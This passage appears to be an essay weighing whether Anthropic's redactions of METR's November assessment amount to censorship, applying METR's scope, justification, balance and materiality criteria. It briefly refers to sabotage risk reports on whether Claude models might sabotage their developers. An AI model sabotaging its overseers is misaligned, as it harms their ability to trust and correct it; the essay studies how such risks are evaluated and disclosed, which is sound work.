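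The work of reporters and evaluators overlaps. The Associated Press created new evidence when it counted civilian deaths in Iraqi hospitals. METR's November assessment was closer to reporting because it relied heavily on interviews and on data that Anthropic already had. An employee could in principle have revealed much of it. It is more useful to ask whether the fact existed before the outsider looked for it. If it didn't, a good contract should protect the experiment as well as the report, perhaps by letting a third party keep the raw results.

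### Is a redacted risk report censored?

A company can redact its own risk report or an outsider's report about the company. Redacting its own report is secrecy, because the company is withholding its own words. The redactions can still mislead readers, so it helps if an outsider sees the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low.

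METR's November assessment is the harder case, because METR was the author and Anthropic made the redactions.

The case for calling this censorship is that METR wanted to tell the public something and Anthropic, the subject of its report, stopped it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration, so they affected more than background material. Anthropic also had a share sale to consider, and METR could not get the data elsewhere.

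Infobae uses the Spanish verb *censurar* for Anthropic's right to redact. This is weak evidence that its reporter considered redaction a form of censorship, because Spanish speakers also use the word for blacking out text.

METR, however, accepted the terms voluntarily, and without them there would probably have been no report. The report's readers know that Anthropic removed evidence, and METR could still publish its conclusions, including its criticism of Anthropic's August report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that the company is still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

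A more general objection is that private confidentiality is never censorship. A company that keeps its own secrets doesn't stop anyone else from speaking, and a person who signs a contract has chosen to be bound by it. If every confidentiality agreement were censorship, a hospital that told a visiting researcher not to publish patients' names would be a censor, and we could no longer use the word to identify which restrictions to worry about.

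This objection is right about ordinary confidentiality, but it would also excuse OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements, which were private contracts too. Those agreements banned even criticism that revealed no secret, as a government censor does, although a court rather than the police would have enforced them. An evaluator who signs an agreement also can't consent on behalf of the public, which had no part in it.

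Whether a redaction is censorship seems to depend more on what the company removes, and why, than on whether the company is private. A redaction is confidentiality when the company would have a good reason to make it even if the information were flattering. It is private censorship when the company removes something because it is embarrassing, or uses a secret as an excuse to remove a criticism. On the public evidence, Anthropic's redactions look more like confidentiality, mainly because the company left an unfavourable conclusion in place. But this is a judgement about motive, and the evidence about motive is largely missing.

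When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it considered the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they were material. METR designed these useful criteria for redactions in Anthropic's report, but they work at least as well for redactions in METR's report.

| METR's criterion | What the public knows about November | What would point towards censorship |
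|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic removed unfavourable evidence more often than equally sensitive favourable evidence |
| Justification | Anthropic says the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster | Rival developers already knew most of them |
| Balance | METR published conclusions and a general account of the evidence | Anthropic refused a rounded figure or a delayed release that would have protected its secrets |
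| Materiality | METR says the public has to rely heavily on its judgement | The missing evidence would change a careful reader's conclusion |

It is already fairly clear that redactions can be material. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato could say that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. According to the German text on uncutnews.ch, METR could say in November only that it had described or otherwise explained all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. But a material restriction is not necessarily censorship, because the most important evidence may also be the most useful to a competitor.

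Only someone who can compare the full report with the public one can apply the other three criteria. METR can do this, but the published terms of the November project, unlike those of its October agreement with Anthropic, gave it no clear right to argue publicly that particular redactions were unjustified. A second evaluator or a congressional committee could also compare the texts and ask engineers at another developer whether they already knew what Anthropic had removed.

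The same test would apply differently to evaluators in Anthropic's first tier, who need the company's approval to publish anything. NDTV notes that SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, so this rule hasn't stopped it from publishing. If Anthropic refused to approve a later review that contained no secrets but criticised its safeguards, it would find it very hard to justify the refusal on grounds of confidentiality.
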